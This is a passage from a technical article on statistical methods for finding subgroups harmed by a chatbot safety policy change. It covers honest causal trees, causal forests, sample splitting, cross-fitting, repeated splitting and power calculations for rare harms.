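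This problem also arises in clinical trials, even when the subgroups are chosen in advance. *Interpretable subgroup identification across survival and generalized-linear outcomes* (2026) explains that a worrying subgroup can be found either by searching the data or by examining many prespecified subgroups and singling one out. Honest estimation corrects for the search but not for the singling out. *Co-Supervised Tree Synthesis for Interpretable Subgroup Identification and Honest Treatment Effect Inference* therefore adds a resampling procedure for anyone who wants to report the best leaf of an honest tree. The procedure gives a lower bound for the largest leaf effect that accounts for how the leaf was selected. Without this correction, if eight leaves have equal true effects, a one-sided 95% bound for the leaf with the highest estimate is correct only 66% of the time.

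Evaluators can avoid the exaggeration more easily by naming the worst leaf from the partition sample, but they may then name the wrong leaf. Suppose the policy raises the rate of harmful conversations by 2 points in one of the eight leaves and has no effect in the rest. Taking the leaves as given, the harmed leaf ranks first in a given half only about 61% of the time. If evaluators pick the top leaf in the estimation sample, they report 2.4 points on average, although the true effect in the leaves they pick averages 1.2. If they pick it in the partition sample, they report 1.2 points on average, which is right for the leaves they name but well below the 2-point increase in the harmed leaf.

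Naming the leaf in advance removes what Berman and colleagues call the selective winner's curse. The global error remains but changes direction, so the worst harm now looks milder than it is. Based on their simulations of competing treatments, the researchers match the method to the situation. Cross-fitting, which also chooses and measures on different data, did best when the treatments were similar. The uncorrected estimate did best when they differed greatly.

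Showing that one leaf is the most harmed requires comparisons between leaves, which are noisier than the estimates for individual leaves. The difference between two leaves here has a standard error of 1.7 points, so a single planned comparison needs a gap of 3.3 points to reach significance, and the top leaf must be compared with seven others. Even if it clearly differed from them all, it would be the most harmed only among these eight leaves. A leaf with a mild average effect could contain a worse-hit group, which a tree built from a different random split of the data might have found. Huang, Tang and Kenney (2025), in *Distilling heterogeneous treatment effects*, warn that causal trees can be highly unstable even with small amounts of noise. They propose an index of how similar the resulting subgroups are, to help researchers choose a more stable method. A stable leaf would make a ranking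 more credible, but the ranking would still require comparisons between leaves.

### Eight intervals at once

Athey and Imbens end their paper with the broader claim that a researcher can use their method to discover subpopulations with unusually high or low effects and report confidence intervals "without concern about multiple testing". *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) describes the method in nearly the same words.

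This is correct for the search, which doesn't use the estimation sample, but a claim about all eight final results together needs a correction. Each 95% interval has a 5% chance of missing the true effect, so the chance that all eight contain the true effects is 0.95 to the power of 8, or 66%. If the policy affects nobody, about one audit in three will still report a significant effect in at least one leaf. The Bonferroni correction, for example, would widen each interval from plus or minus 2.4 points to plus or minus 3.3.

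Athey and Imbens's own argument leads to the same conclusion. They say that honest estimates have the same large-sample properties as they would if the partition had come from outside. An honest leaf is therefore only as good as a prespecified subgroup, and a trial with eight honest leaves has eight chances of a false finding, just like a trial with eight prespecified subgroups. Their suggested use also invites the re-selection described above, because an evaluator who scans the honest estimates for unusually high ones is choosing leaves by their results.

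The phrase "multiple testing" thus covers both searching over hundreds of combinations and reading a list of eight results. The method solves the first problem, which researchers feared more and which is far more dangerous. But a reader who takes the sentence literally will trust a table of leaves too much, especially its top row.

### From a leaf to a person

Suppose the honest estimate for a leaf is exactly right, and 10% of its users have a harmful conversation under the old policy and 12% under the new one. The average effect is an increase of 2 percentage points, but we can't work out from these figures how many users the new policy harmed.

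If 10% of users have a harmful conversation under the old policy and 12% do under the new one, the new policy could have caused a harmful conversation for 2% of users and prevented none. It could also have caused one for 12% and prevented one for another 10%. Both possibilities fit the data equally well because each user gets only one policy. A larger sample would measure the two rates more precisely, but the share of users harmed could still be anywhere from 2% to 12%.

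Even in the worse case, the policy left at least 88% of the leaf unharmed, so the prediction "this person will be harmed" is false for most people in the leaf. The honest estimate is that the new policy raises the chance of a harmful conversation by 2 points for a user drawn at random from the leaf. For a user with known characteristics, the added risk may be higher or lower than this average. *Estimation and Inference of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Random Forests* (Wager and Athey, 2017) therefore describes a single causal tree as a source of estimates for subgroups, not of personalised predictions.

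### Leaves with almost nobody in them

The claim about one leaf's average effect is also limited, because it depends on the number of users in the leaf, and tree algorithms can create leaves with very few. Cattaneo and colleagues analyse this problem in the June 2026 revision of their paper on the accuracy limits of causal trees. They use a setting that favours the method, in which assignment is random, extreme noise is rare, and the treatment has the same effect on everybody. Any cut the tree makes is therefore a response to noise.

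They study the worst-case error, meaning the largest error of the tree's estimate anywhere in the range of the characteristics. The error of an ordinary average falls with the square root of the sample size n, so a hundred times as many users make it ten times smaller. For honest trees, Cattaneo and colleagues prove that for every b between 0 and 1,

lim inf P( max over x of |τ̂(x) − τ| ≥ C n^(−b/2) ) ≥ C′ b,

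where the limit is for growing n, and C and C′ are positive constants that do not depend on n. However large the test, there remains some chance that the worst error is at least C n^(−b/2). With b = 0.1, a hundred times as many users lower this threshold by only a fifth. Since b can be as close to zero as one likes, the worst-case error falls more slowly than any power of the sample size. The guaranteed probability shrinks along with b, however, so the theorem does not imply that most trees fail this badly.

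The cause is that the algorithm tends to choose lopsided cuts. When the effect is the same for every user, it picks whichever cut shows the largest difference by chance, often one near the end of a characteristic's range. Suppose it sorts 20,000 users by age. Moving a cut from the 10,000th user to the 10,100th hardly changes the average on either side, so the cuts in the middle amount to only a few separate comparisons. Moving it from the 10th user to the 110th replaces most of the data on the short side, so a large difference is much more likely to arise by chance near the ends.

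The paper's bounds imply that, in large samples, the first cut leaves at most n^b of the n users on one side with probability at least b/e, where e ≈ 2.72. For b = ½, that probability is at least 18%. With 20,000 users, n^½ is about 141, so as a rough guide, nearly one chatbot test in five could begin by splitting off a group of 141 users or fewer. With 70 users on each policy, the estimate for such a group has a standard error of 5 points.

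Sample splitting barely changes the result. It only removes a factor of √(log log n) from the threshold in the theorem, which is about 1.5 for 20,000 users and 1.7 for a billion. Cattaneo, Klusowski and Yu (2026) say in a set of slides from March, *The Honest Truth About Causal Trees*, that sample splitting "does not help". That is fair for the worst-case rate but misleading as a general verdict, because splitting still removes the selection bias. With splitting, the estimate for a leaf of 141 users is unbiased, but it may be too noisy to be useful.

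Tiny leaves also threaten the confidence intervals. An ordinary interval assumes that the estimate follows a bell curve, which requires a reasonable number of users in the leaf. *Co-Supervised Tree Synthesis* proves that honest intervals have the right coverage as the estimation sample grows, but the proof keeps the leaf fixed while more users are added to it. The proof is therefore consistent with the theorem of Cattaneo and colleagues, in which the algorithm grows a new tree at each sample size and the smallest leaf may stay small however many users the test has.

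### Do minimum leaf sizes answer the objection?

The theorem applies to trees with no rule about balance or minimum leaf size, except that no group can be empty. In their simulations, Athey and Imbens required at least 25 treated and 25 control units in every leaf, so they did not use this unrestricted algorithm. Most users may also be little affected. Cattaneo and colleagues show that in the same constant-effect setting, an honest tree with up to K levels of cuts has an average squared error of at most a constant times 2^K (log n)^5 / n. As n grows, this bound falls almost as fast as the error of an ordinary average.

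The two results are consistent because a tiny leaf contains too few people to add much to the average error. Suppose the tree puts 141 of the 20,000 users in one leaf and the rest in another. The standard error is 5 points for the small leaf and 0.43 for the large one, but the root mean squared error over all users is only 0.6 points. That is acceptable for a provider that wants good predictions for its typical user. It is a problem for an evaluator looking for the worst-hit group, because the small leaf's estimate is much more likely than the large leaf's to rank as the worst.

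How much a minimum leaf size helps depends on how large it is. The causalTree documentation lists a default of two treated and two control units per leaf, as Cattaneo and colleagues report, although its example code uses 20. If 10% of conversations are harmful, a leaf with two users on each policy has a standard error of 30 percentage points. Even 25 users on each policy give a standard error of 8.5 points, with only two or three harmful conversations expected per policy, too few for the bell curve to be a good approximation. Keeping the standard error at or below 2 points requires at least 450 users on each policy in every leaf. Athey and Imbens could use 25 because their simulated outcomes had very little noise.

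A fixed minimum leaf size limits the error in the worst leaf, but the worst-case error will not keep falling as the sample grows unless the minimum grows too, so a fixed minimum does not restore the theorem's rate. The noise penalty in the honest splitting criterion also does not discourage small leaves, because it is about the same for them as for large ones.

Stricter rules can make small harmed groups harder to find. A common rule, α-regularity, requires each cut to leave at least a fraction α of the users being split on each side. If a policy harms only the 1% of users with the highest value of some characteristic, an unrestricted tree can isolate them with one cut. With α at 20%, the tree needs at least three cuts on that characteristic, and it has to find each one despite noise in the data. A minimum leaf size can likewise merge a small harmed group with unharmed neighbours, which dilutes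 the estimated harm.

Cattaneo and colleagues found this pattern in simulations with a modest sample of 1,000 units, two characteristics and no effect for anyone. They grew trees with one to five levels of cuts. The error was smallest for units in the middle of the range on both characteristics and increased towards the edges and with every added level, with or without honesty. They found a similar pattern when they resampled data from a large American job-training experiment, in which many participants shared the same recorded values. For a chatbot provider, the edges would be the youngest users, the newest accounts or the heaviest users, who may be the people a safety evaluator most wants to know about.

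### Forests and the people they sort

Wager and Athey's causal forest addresses the instability of single trees by averaging many of them. For each tree, the algorithm draws a random subsample of the data and divides it into two halves. It places the cuts using the outcomes in one half and estimates the effects in the leaves from the other. Then it draws a new subsample, divides it afresh and repeats. With B trees, the estimate for a person with characteristics x is the average

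τ̂(x) = (1/B) Σ τ̂_b(x).

Each tree is honest, but no data are wasted, because a user whose data help place the cuts in one tree helps measure effects in another. The estimates vary smoothly from person to person instead of jumping at the edge of a leaf. Wager and Athey prove that, for any given set of characteristics, the estimate approximately follows a bell curve centred on the true effect, so analysts can compute a confidence interval. Their proof assumes that the trees are α-regular, which rules out the lopsided cuts just described. It also assumes that true average outcomes change gradually with the characteristics.

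But across the forest as a whole, every user's outcome has influenced both the cuts and the estimates. This is a problem if evaluators use the forest to sort users, for example by ranking them by predicted effect, dividing them at the median and comparing the average effects in the two halves. The groups still depend on the outcomes even if the software predicts each user's effect from only those trees that did not use that user's data. Suppose Portuguese-speaking users happened, by chance, to have more harmful conversations under the new policy. Each of them gets a high prediction based on the others' outcomes, so they all land in the "high-harm" half, where evaluators count the same chance outcomes again as evidence of harm.

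*Note on testing for heterogeneity with grf* (Coppock and Offer-Westort, 2025) shows how serious this can be. Coppock simulated experiments on 500 to 5,000 people in which the treatment had no effect on anyone, though five yes-or-no characteristics influenced the outcome. He fitted a causal forest with grf, a widely used software package, divided people at the median predicted effect and tested whether the effects in the two halves differed. The test found "significant" differences far more often than it should have, and the problem got worse as the sample grew. He was following a published procedure that Susan Athey and Stefan Wager had themselves called "somewhat heuristic", because the groups are not independent of the scores used to measure the effects.

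Offer-Westort first tried to remove the false findings by fitting a forest on one half of the people and using it to rank the other half, but the false findings persisted. She suspected the scores she used to estimate the effects. Each score combines a person's outcome with predictions from a model, and that model was fitted on the same half as the forest, so noise from that half could still affect both the ranking and the estimates.

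The version that worked keeps ranking people entirely separate from estimating the effects on them. It fits one forest to each half of the data. It uses half B's forest to rank the people in half A, and only half A's own data and forest to estimate the effects on them. The halves then switch roles. This gives one p-value for each half, and the rate of false findings returned to normal. Reporting only the smaller p-value would introduce selection again.

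### Testing in sequence

The two p-values can't be combined as if they were independent, because the two tests tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose the treatment affects everyone equally, but by chance the noise in half A resembles the noise in half B. The ranking from each half will then seem to work in the other.

Wager (2024), in *Sequential Validation of Treatment Heterogeneity*, offers a remedy based on earlier work by Alexander Luedtke and Mark van der Laan. The analyst divides the data at random into K folds, trains a model on the first fold and tests its ranking on the second, then trains on the first two and tests on the third, and so on. Each test produces a statistic T_k that follows a standard bell curve if the ranking captures no real differences. The combined statistic is

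(T₂ + T₃ + … + T_K) / √(K − 1).

Each model learns only from earlier folds and is tested on a fold that no earlier step has used. If there are no real differences, the next statistic still averages zero, whatever happened in the earlier folds. This prevents the double counting that occurs when two halves test each other's rankings, and the sum has roughly the spread the formula assumes.

Wager compared three ways of combining the results in simulated experiments with 1,000 people, ten characteristics and five folds, using causal forests for the rankings. The tests had a nominal false positive rate of 5%.

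| Way of combining the folds | Significant results, no effect on anyone | Significant results, real differences |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-validation, treating the folds as independent | 9.7% | 83% |
| Ordinary cross-validation, taking the median p-value | 0.2% | 21% |
| Sequential validation | 5.2% | 66% |

Ordinary cross-validation with the folds treated as independent produced nearly twice as many false positives as it should have, so its high detection rate isn't a reason to prefer it. Taking the median didn't produce too many false positives, but it missed most of the real differences. Sequential validation found three times as many real differences as the median did and kept the false positive rate close to 5%. Wager describes the real differences in this simulation as easy to find, so detection rates for a typical safety change could be much lower.

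Wager's note comments on a paper by Victor Chernozhukov and colleagues, who recommend repeating the analysis over many random splits. Their reply, *Comment on "Sequential validation of treatment heterogeneity"* (2025), confirms that the sequential method detects more than a simple two-part split. It also reports that repeating the sequential method over 100 splits makes false findings much rarer and detects real differences more often. The analyst fixes the number of splits and the rule for combining them in advance, so this differs from redrawing a split until it gives the desired result.

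The sequential test can show that people whom a model predicts will suffer more harm do, on average, suffer more. But the model changes from fold to fold, so a user in the high-harm half under one model may be in the other half under the next. A significant result is therefore good evidence that the policy affects users differently, but it does not show which named group the policy harmed or by how much, which auditors usually want to know.

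## What does splitting cost, and which harms can it miss?

Splitting the data costs an evaluator twice. With fewer users in the partition sample, the right group is harder to find, and with fewer in the estimation sample, the effect in that group is harder to measure. A power calculation shows the size of both losses. Schultzberg (2026), in *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner*, gives the number of users a test needs on each policy as

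n = 2σ²(z_{α/2} + z_β)² / δ².

Here δ is the smallest effect the test should detect and σ² is the variance of the outcome. The two z values, taken from the bell curve, are 1.96 for the usual 5% significance threshold and 0.84 for 80% power. Solving for δ gives 2.8 standard errors.

In the running example, a subgroup named in advance has 1,000 users on each policy. The standard error of its estimated effect is 1.34 points, so the evaluators can detect an effect of about 3.8 points with 80% power. After an even split, they measure the effect on only 500 users per policy, and the smallest effect they can detect with the same power rises to about 5.3 points. From a base rate of 10%, the new policy would have to increase the share of users with harmful conversations by more than half for the evaluators to detect the increase reliably. To detect a 3.8-point effect after splitting, the provider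 would have to double the test to 80,000 users.

The 5.3-point figure applies only if the evaluators picked the right group. Suppose the policy raises the rate by 3.8 points in one of the 20 subgroups and has no effect in the others. The harmed subgroup ranks first in the partition sample only about 56% of the time. When it does, the estimation sample gives a significant result about 52% of the time. The evaluators therefore find and confirm the harm in about 29% of tests, compared with 80% if they had named the subgroup beforehand. They would find and confirm even a 5.3-point harm only 64% of the time.

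The loss of detection power can be the larger of the two losses. *Selecting predictive biomarkers from genomic data* simulated a search for genetic markers with weak effects. The power to detect the true markers fell from about 90% with the full data to between 35% and 45% after splitting.

Evaluators can recover some precision without more users. *Adaptive sample splitting for randomization tests* (2025) notes that tests lack power in small subgroups, and suggests adjusting the outcomes with a regression model to reduce their variance. If last month's behaviour explained 30% of the variation in this month's, the detectable effect after an even split would fall from 5.3 to 4.4 points. Last month's behaviour would have to explain 50% of the variation to fully offset the split, which would be hard to achieve with a yes-or-no outcome. Fitting one model across all the subgroups also makes their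 p-values dependent on each other.

### Rare harms

A base rate of 10% is generous. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Suppose a provider wants to know whether a safety change halves an outcome this rare, from 0.15% to 0.075%, in one subgroup. The two policies now have noticeably different variances, so their sum replaces 2σ² in the formula:

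n = (0.0015 × 0.9985 + 0.00075 × 0.99925) × 2.8² / 0.00075² ≈ 31,000.

The provider needs about 31,000 users on each policy within that subgroup, or about 62,000 if it uses half of them for discovery. If the subgroup makes up 5% of all users, the whole test needs about 1.25 million people without a split and 2.5 million with one. The 31,000 users on each policy would produce only about 47 cases under the old policy and 24 under the new, so even a large improvement like a halving amounts to a difference of about two dozen people.

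A real test would probably need more users, because it would count harmful responses by the model rather than all conversations that show signs of suicidal intent. If the model responds badly in one such conversation in ten, the outcome is ten times rarer, and detecting a halving of its rate takes about ten times as many users.

Automated detection can increase the number of users a test needs. OpenAI explains that a system that catches a useful share of rare conversations has to tolerate some false positives. Suppose the provider's classifier catches every true case but wrongly flags 0.15% of users under either policy. The measured rate then falls from 0.30% under one policy to 0.225% under the other. The difference is still 0.075 percentage points, but the false positives add noise, so the test needs about 73,000 users per policy instead of 31,000, before any split.

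Because the events are so rare, OpenAI also runs structured tests before deployment, using scenarios chosen to be likely to produce bad responses. These tests produce plenty of failures to count, but OpenAI warns that their error rates don't represent average use, and the tests can't replace a comparison of real user groups.

### "No significant harm" in a small leaf

When an outcome is rare, a small leaf may contain no cases. If an honest leaf has 500 users on each policy, and the true rates are 0.15% and 0.075%, about a third of tests will find no cases under either policy. Even with zero cases among 500 users, the 95% upper limit for the true rate is about 0.6%, four times the base rate the provider was worried about.

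Common outcomes have the same problem, but less severely. In the earlier example of users who write in Portuguese, the honest estimate was minus 0.6 points, with an interval from minus 4.3 to 3.1. An auditor could truthfully report no significant harm, although the data are compatible with a 3-point increase on a base rate of 10%. In a leaf with 25 users on each policy, a test would miss a doubling of that rate about four times in five.

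To claim that a group is safe, evaluators need a non-inferiority test, which checks whether the data rule out a harm larger than a margin fixed in advance. If the margin is 2 points and the policy truly has no effect, the test needs about 3,500 users on each policy in the group to have 80% power, but the Portuguese-language leaf had 500.

Larger leaves give narrower intervals, but they can still reduce power if they mix harmed users with unaffected ones. If a policy harms 2,000 users and the tree puts them in a leaf with 2,000 unaffected ones, the average effect halves while the standard error falls by only 29%. The estimation half would detect a 5-point harm 75% of the time in a leaf of only the harmed users, but it would detect the 2.5-point average in the larger leaf only 46% of the time. *Adaptive discovery of effect modification in matched observational studies* (2026) describes the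 same problem in simulations with tree-based groups, where raising the minimum group size can scatter the affected people across different groups and reduce power.

*Sample size planning for conditional counterfactual mean estimation* (2024) sets a minimum number of people for each treatment within each group, for evaluators who plan to report on every group in a partition. The smallest group therefore determines the size of the experiment. A provider needs about 140,000 users in total to detect a 2-point harm in a group with 5% of its users, or 280,000 if it splits them evenly between finding the groups and measuring the harm.

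### Separate budgets for false alarms and missed harms

In a safety test, evaluators can report a harm that doesn't exist or clear a policy that harms somebody. The usual corrections for multiple testing limit the first error but make the second more likely, because they require stronger evidence to report any harm, including a real one.

In *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024) examine Spotify's rules for releasing product changes and show that the right correction depends on the decision. If one significant improvement among several metrics is enough for a release, each metric adds a chance of a false success, so the significance threshold has to be divided among them. Guardrail metrics, which must not get worse by more than a set margin, all have to pass. An extra guardrail therefore can't make a wrong release more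 likely, but it gives a good change another chance to fail, so the permitted rate of missed passes has to be divided among the guardrails. With ten independent guardrails, each with 80% power, a harmless change passes all ten less than 11% of the time.

Suppose a provider will launch a policy only if all eight leaves, or groups of users, pass a non-inferiority test. If each test has 80% power, a policy that harms nobody passes all eight about 17% of the time. To raise this to 80%, each test needs 97.5% power, which takes about twice as many users per leaf. The provider doesn't need a stricter significance threshold for each leaf, because one failure is enough to block the launch. An auditor who will announce a harm if any leaf shows one needs a stricter one.

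The right threshold depends on the consequences of false alarms and missed effects. Schultzberg argues for strict thresholds in product tests because a false positive makes a team ship a feature that does nothing, and he cites an estimate that about 70% of the effects companies test are zero. In a search for harm, missing a real effect may be worse than raising a false alarm. An evaluator could therefore use a lenient threshold to choose groups for follow-up and a strict one for public claims. Raising the accepted chance of falsely flagging harm from 2.5% to 20% per group lowers the effect detectable in 500 users per policy from 5.3 to 3.2 points. Across 20 unaffected groups, the lenient threshold produces about four false alarms, which is tolerable if each leads only to a new test on new users.

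### When honest forests predict less accurately

Hou and Fernández-Loría question whether honesty should be the default for causal forests. They used 7,500 benchmark datasets that combined real characteristics from an infant health study with simulated outcomes, so the true effects were known. Each dataset had 4,802 people and 58 characteristics. They assigned treatment at random, trained an honest and an adaptive forest on 4,000 people, and compared the predicted effects with the true ones for the rest. In the 7,004 datasets where at least one forest detected differences in effect, the adaptive forest was more accurate about three times in four.

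The gap depended on how much the effects varied compared with the noise in the outcomes. When they varied a lot, the honest forest needed up to 27% more data to match the adaptive one. In the 10% of datasets with the weakest signal, it needed about 7% less.

Hou and Fernández-Loría explain this with a tree that makes a single cut. Only one of several yes-or-no characteristics matters: people who have it gain θ from the treatment, and people who don't have it lose θ. A cut on any other characteristic gives two leaves with an average effect of zero. An honest tree has no estimation bias, so for people who have the characteristic, its estimate averages θ after the right cut and zero after a wrong one. An adaptive tree exaggerates the effect after the right cut, but it makes that cut more often because it searches with all the data. They prove that in this example the adaptive tree's prediction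 is closer to θ on average than the honest tree's.

Suppose that in the chatbot test, 20 unrelated characteristics each divide the 40,000 users in half, and the new policy raises the rate of harmful conversations by 0.75 points among new accounts and lowers it by 0.75 points among old ones. These are the approximate results for a user with a new account.

| | Honest tree | Adaptive tree |
|---|---|---|
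| Chance of cutting on account age | 37% | 63% |
| Average estimate after that cut (points) | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| Average estimate over all tests (points) | 0.28 | 0.57 |

The true effect is 0.75, so the adaptive tree is closer when all tests are taken together. Its exaggeration partly offsets the tests in which it missed the right characteristic. This helps a provider that uses predictions to decide which users should get the new policy, because it acts on every prediction and so cares about the total error.

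A public claim about a named group, by contrast, needs an interval that contains the group's true effect as often as it should. An auditor would report harm to new accounts only in tests where the tree made that cut, and in those tests the adaptive estimate is about a fifth too high. Readers see only that estimate, so wrong cuts in other, unreported tests can't offset the error. Hou and Fernández-Loría accept that honesty has theoretical support for intervals and tests, and they suggest using an honest forest for those and a separate adaptive one for predictions. Their 27% figure is therefore not an argument against honest estimation in an audit. It also understates the extra data an audit needs, because a single honest tree can't reuse people's data as a forest does. With an even split, the tree needs twice as many users to measure a named group with the same precision.

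An adaptive forest may not predict better for a chatbot, either. If the policy's effect varied between users with a standard deviation of 2 points, the variance of the effects would be less than half a percent of the variance of the outcome. A very large test can compensate for so weak a signal, but in a modest one honesty might help, as it did in some of the datasets. Hou and Fernández-Loría doubt that causal forests are the right tool at all when the signal is that weak.

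### How much data to spend on finding the groups

Evaluators split the sample evenly by convention, but they can choose another ratio. In the table, the policy raises the rate of harmful conversations by 5 percentage points for a subgroup with 5% of the users in the chatbot test and affects nobody else. The evaluators test only the subgroup that ranks first in the partition sample.

| Share of data for measuring | Users per policy for finding / measuring | Harmed subgroup ranks first | Significant result if it does | Both |
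|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 700 / 300 | 87% | 53% | 46% |
| 50% | 500 / 500 | 76% | 75% | 57% |
| 60% | 400 / 600 | 68% | 82% | 56% |
| 75% | 250 / 750 | 51% | 90% | 46% |
| 90% | 100 / 900 | 28% | 94% | 26% |

The best ratio is near the middle, and moving from 50% to 60% makes almost no difference. Yin and Small (2026), in *Optimal Sample Splitting for Observational Studies*, found the same shape in simulations that used one part of the data to choose among outcomes and the other to test them. Power followed an upside-down U with a flat top. They recommend keeping about 60% of the data for the final tests when controlling the family-wise error rate, the probability of any false finding, and about 90% when controlling the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among those reported. (One passage of the paper assigns these percentages to the planning sample by mistake.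 Its algorithm and its worked example use them for the final analysis.)

The best ratio also depends on how many subgroups the evaluators carry forward. If they keep the top five instead of one, they are less likely to miss the harmed subgroup, so they can use less data for the partition and more for measurement. With 75% of the data for measurement and a Bonferroni correction for five tests, they would find the 5-point harm about 64% of the time, more often than with any ratio in the table. *Protocols for Observational Studies* (2024) used a quarter of the data to choose subgroups in a study of parasite infection. The evidence for an effect then withstood more hidden bias than it did with subgroups chosen in advance, so a small partition sample can be worth the data it uses.

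Splitting may not be worthwhile when the list of candidates is short. Testing all 20 subgroups on the full data with a Bonferroni correction would detect the 5-point harm about 76% of the time. In Yin and Small's simulation with 1,000 outcomes, 200 matched pairs and no hidden bias, Bonferroni on the full data had a power of 35%, compared with 31% for the best split with the same kind of error control. Splitting is more useful when the evaluators can't list the candidates beforehand, as with a tree that may cut the data anywhere.

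Advice on how to split the data for trees and forests seems to conflict. In the master's thesis *The Causal Tree Estimator for Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, Margad-Erdene tried different ratios for honest trees on simulated samples of 100 to 500 people. In the larger samples, using anywhere from 30% to 70% of the data for estimation gave similar accuracy. In small, noisy samples, 50% to 70% worked best. For small samples, grf-labs, in the manual for its grf software, instead recommends using 70% of the data to choose the cuts and 30% for estimation in the leaves.

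The difference between a tree and a forest probably explains this. In a single tree, each leaf's estimate comes from one set of users, so a small estimation sample makes it noisy. A forest removes much of that noise by averaging up to thousands of leaves that draw on different users, but averaging doesn't help if most of the trees make poor cuts. Safety evaluators who want to report on a named leaf are relying on a single tree. The thesis is still weak evidence for them, because it measured squared error rather than power, and its effects were far larger relative to the noise than a chatbot test is likely to produce. With 80 of 100 people reserved for estimation, its trees often found fewer groups than existed, which made their estimates look stable.

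Providers that enrol users gradually don't have to fix the ratio of discovery to validation data at the start. *External validation of machine learning models* proposes a rule for deciding, as data come in, when to stop discovery and begin validation. The researchers then publish the frozen model before they collect the validation data, so the decision to stop can't depend on the validation results.

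Changing the split ratio does little to help detect harm to a very small group. If the harmed users are 1% of the 40,000, there are 200 of them on each policy. An even split leaves 100 per policy for measurement, and the smallest effect detectable with 80% power is about 12 points, more than a doubling of the base rate. Reserving 90% for measurement lowers this to about 9 points but leaves only 20 of these users per policy in the partition sample, so a tree that requires 25 in every leaf could not isolate the group.

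## Can other methods support subgroup claims with less data?

A single split uses each user's data either to choose the groups or to measure the effects. Several methods make fuller use of the same data, but some support claims about something other than one named group, and the others need a fixed list of candidate groups or an assumption about how effects vary between groups.

### Swapping the halves

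Cross-fitting uses a split in both directions. The evaluators choose a group using half A and measure the safety change's effect on that group in half B. They then do the same with the halves swapped and average the two estimates. With more than two folds, they choose a group using all folds but one, measure the effect in the remaining fold, and repeat until they have measured in each fold once.

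Suppose evaluators divide the 40,000 chatbot users into five folds and use a model to identify the 20% of users in each fold with the greatest predicted harm from the new policy. Each fold contains about 800 of these users on each policy, so its estimate has a standard error of 1.5 points. Averaging the five estimates reduces the standard error to about 0.7 if they are roughly independent, compared with 0.95 after a single even split.

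Imai and Li (2025), in *Comment on "Generic machine learning inference on heterogeneous treatment effects"*, give the variance of such an average over L folds as

V(average) = V(one fold) − ((L − 1)/L) × E[S²],

where S² is the sample variance of the fold estimates. Averaging helps most when the folds disagree. The method, which they set out in *Statistical Inference for Heterogeneous Treatment Effects Discovered by Generic Machine Learning* (2022), works with any prediction model, good or bad. It needs only random assignment, a random sample of users and a random division into folds.

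The average, however, covers five different groups, because each of the five models picks its own "most harmed fifth". It is the mean effect among users whom a model trained on four fifths of the data would pick. A provider can use this figure to judge how well its procedure finds harmed users, but an auditor can't use it to tell the public which users are harmed.

If half A picks users who write in Portuguese and half B picks users under 25, the average of the two estimates describes neither group. Naming a group only when both halves pick it brings back the winner's curse. In the test where the policy affects nobody, the halves pick the same one of the 20 subgroups about one time in 20. That subgroup ranked first in both halves, so its estimate averages 3.5 points in each half and in the mean of the two, which is worse than the 2.5 points of exaggeration without any split. Cross-fitting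 is unbiased only across all tests, because the estimates average slightly below zero in the 19 out of 20 where the halves disagree.

### Repeating the split

The result of a single split also depends on the random seed, so two analysts with the same data can reach different conclusions. In *Generic Machine Learning Inference on Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments*, Chernozhukov, Demirer and colleagues (2025) reduce this dependence by splitting the data many times.

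In each split, they train a prediction model on one part of the data and use it to give every person in the other part a predicted effect S. They don't trust these predictions as estimates. They use them to sort people, often into fifths, and then measure the average effect in each fifth with the data that the model has not seen. They also compare the average characteristics of the most and least affected fifths, and estimate the slope

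β₂ = Cov(τ(X), S) / Var(S).

A slope of 1 means the predicted differences between people are the right size on average, and a slope of 0 means the predictions capture no real differences. The reported value of each quantity is its median across many splits.

An earlier version of the paper, *Generic Machine Learning Inference on Heterogenous Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments* (Chernozhukov, Demirer and colleagues, 2017), applies the method to an experiment that brought microcredit to randomly chosen Moroccan villages. Across 5,551 households, the average effect on yearly business profit was about 1,550 dirhams and was not distinguishable from zero. In the fifth of households with the highest predicted gains, the median estimate over 100 splits was 10,707 dirhams, with a 90% interval from 1,628 to 19,032. The slope was 0.24, so the predicted differences were real but about four times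 too large. This is strong evidence that microcredit helped some households much more than others, but the top fifth was chosen anew in each of the 100 splits.

The same version explains how to combine the p-values. If there is no effect, the p-value in any one split has a 2.5% chance of falling below 0.025, so on average across experiments, 2.5% of splits have a p-value that low. The median is below 0.025 only if at least half of the splits are, and this can happen in at most 5% of experiments, because otherwise the average share would exceed 2.5%. Analysts can therefore double the median p-value and use it as usual. By a similar argument, the medians of the lower and upper limits of many 95% intervals form an interval with guaranteed coverage of 90%.

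This guarantee covers the worst possible dependence between splits, so it is usually too cautious. Imai and Li tested repeated splitting on simulated data with 100, 500 and 2,500 people. With 250 splits, 95% intervals contained the true value nearly 100% of the time. Cross-fitted intervals were also too cautious, but less so, and they took about a fortieth of the computation. They were generally shorter too, although repeated splitting gave intervals about as short in large samples when it also used a model of people's outcomes without treatment. Such caution helps explain why the median p-value missed most of the real differences in Wager's simulation.

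Chernozhukov and colleagues prove that combining splits makes the reported result less variable than using one. But as Cheng, Spector and Janson (2025) point out in *Chiseling*, the combined result is not the effect in any one subgroup. Comparing users' average characteristics doesn't show a subgroup's effect either. For example, 40% of the fifth of users with the highest predicted harm might write in Portuguese, compared with 10% of the fifth with the lowest, even if the policy left most Portuguese-speaking users unaffected.

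### Chiseling away the unharmed users

The method that Cheng and colleagues propose ends with one region, meaning a group defined by users' characteristics, and a valid test of the average effect in it. In a search for harm, it works like this:

1. Start with all users as the candidate region. Set a cutoff for the average harm, such as zero, and a limit on the chance of a false finding, such as 5%.
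2. Reveal the outcomes of a random sample of users, say 20%, and use them to train a model that predicts the harm to each kind of user. Evaluators with good evidence from earlier tests can skip this sample.
3. Shrink the region by cutting away the kinds of user with the lowest predicted harm, until at least one user with an unseen outcome falls outside it.
4. Reveal the outcomes of the users just removed, retrain the model with them, and shrink the region again.
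5. When the model predicts harm above the cutoff for everyone left, test whether the region's average effect exceeds the cutoff. If the test is significant, report the region and stop. If not, continue to shrink and test while some of the 5% remains.

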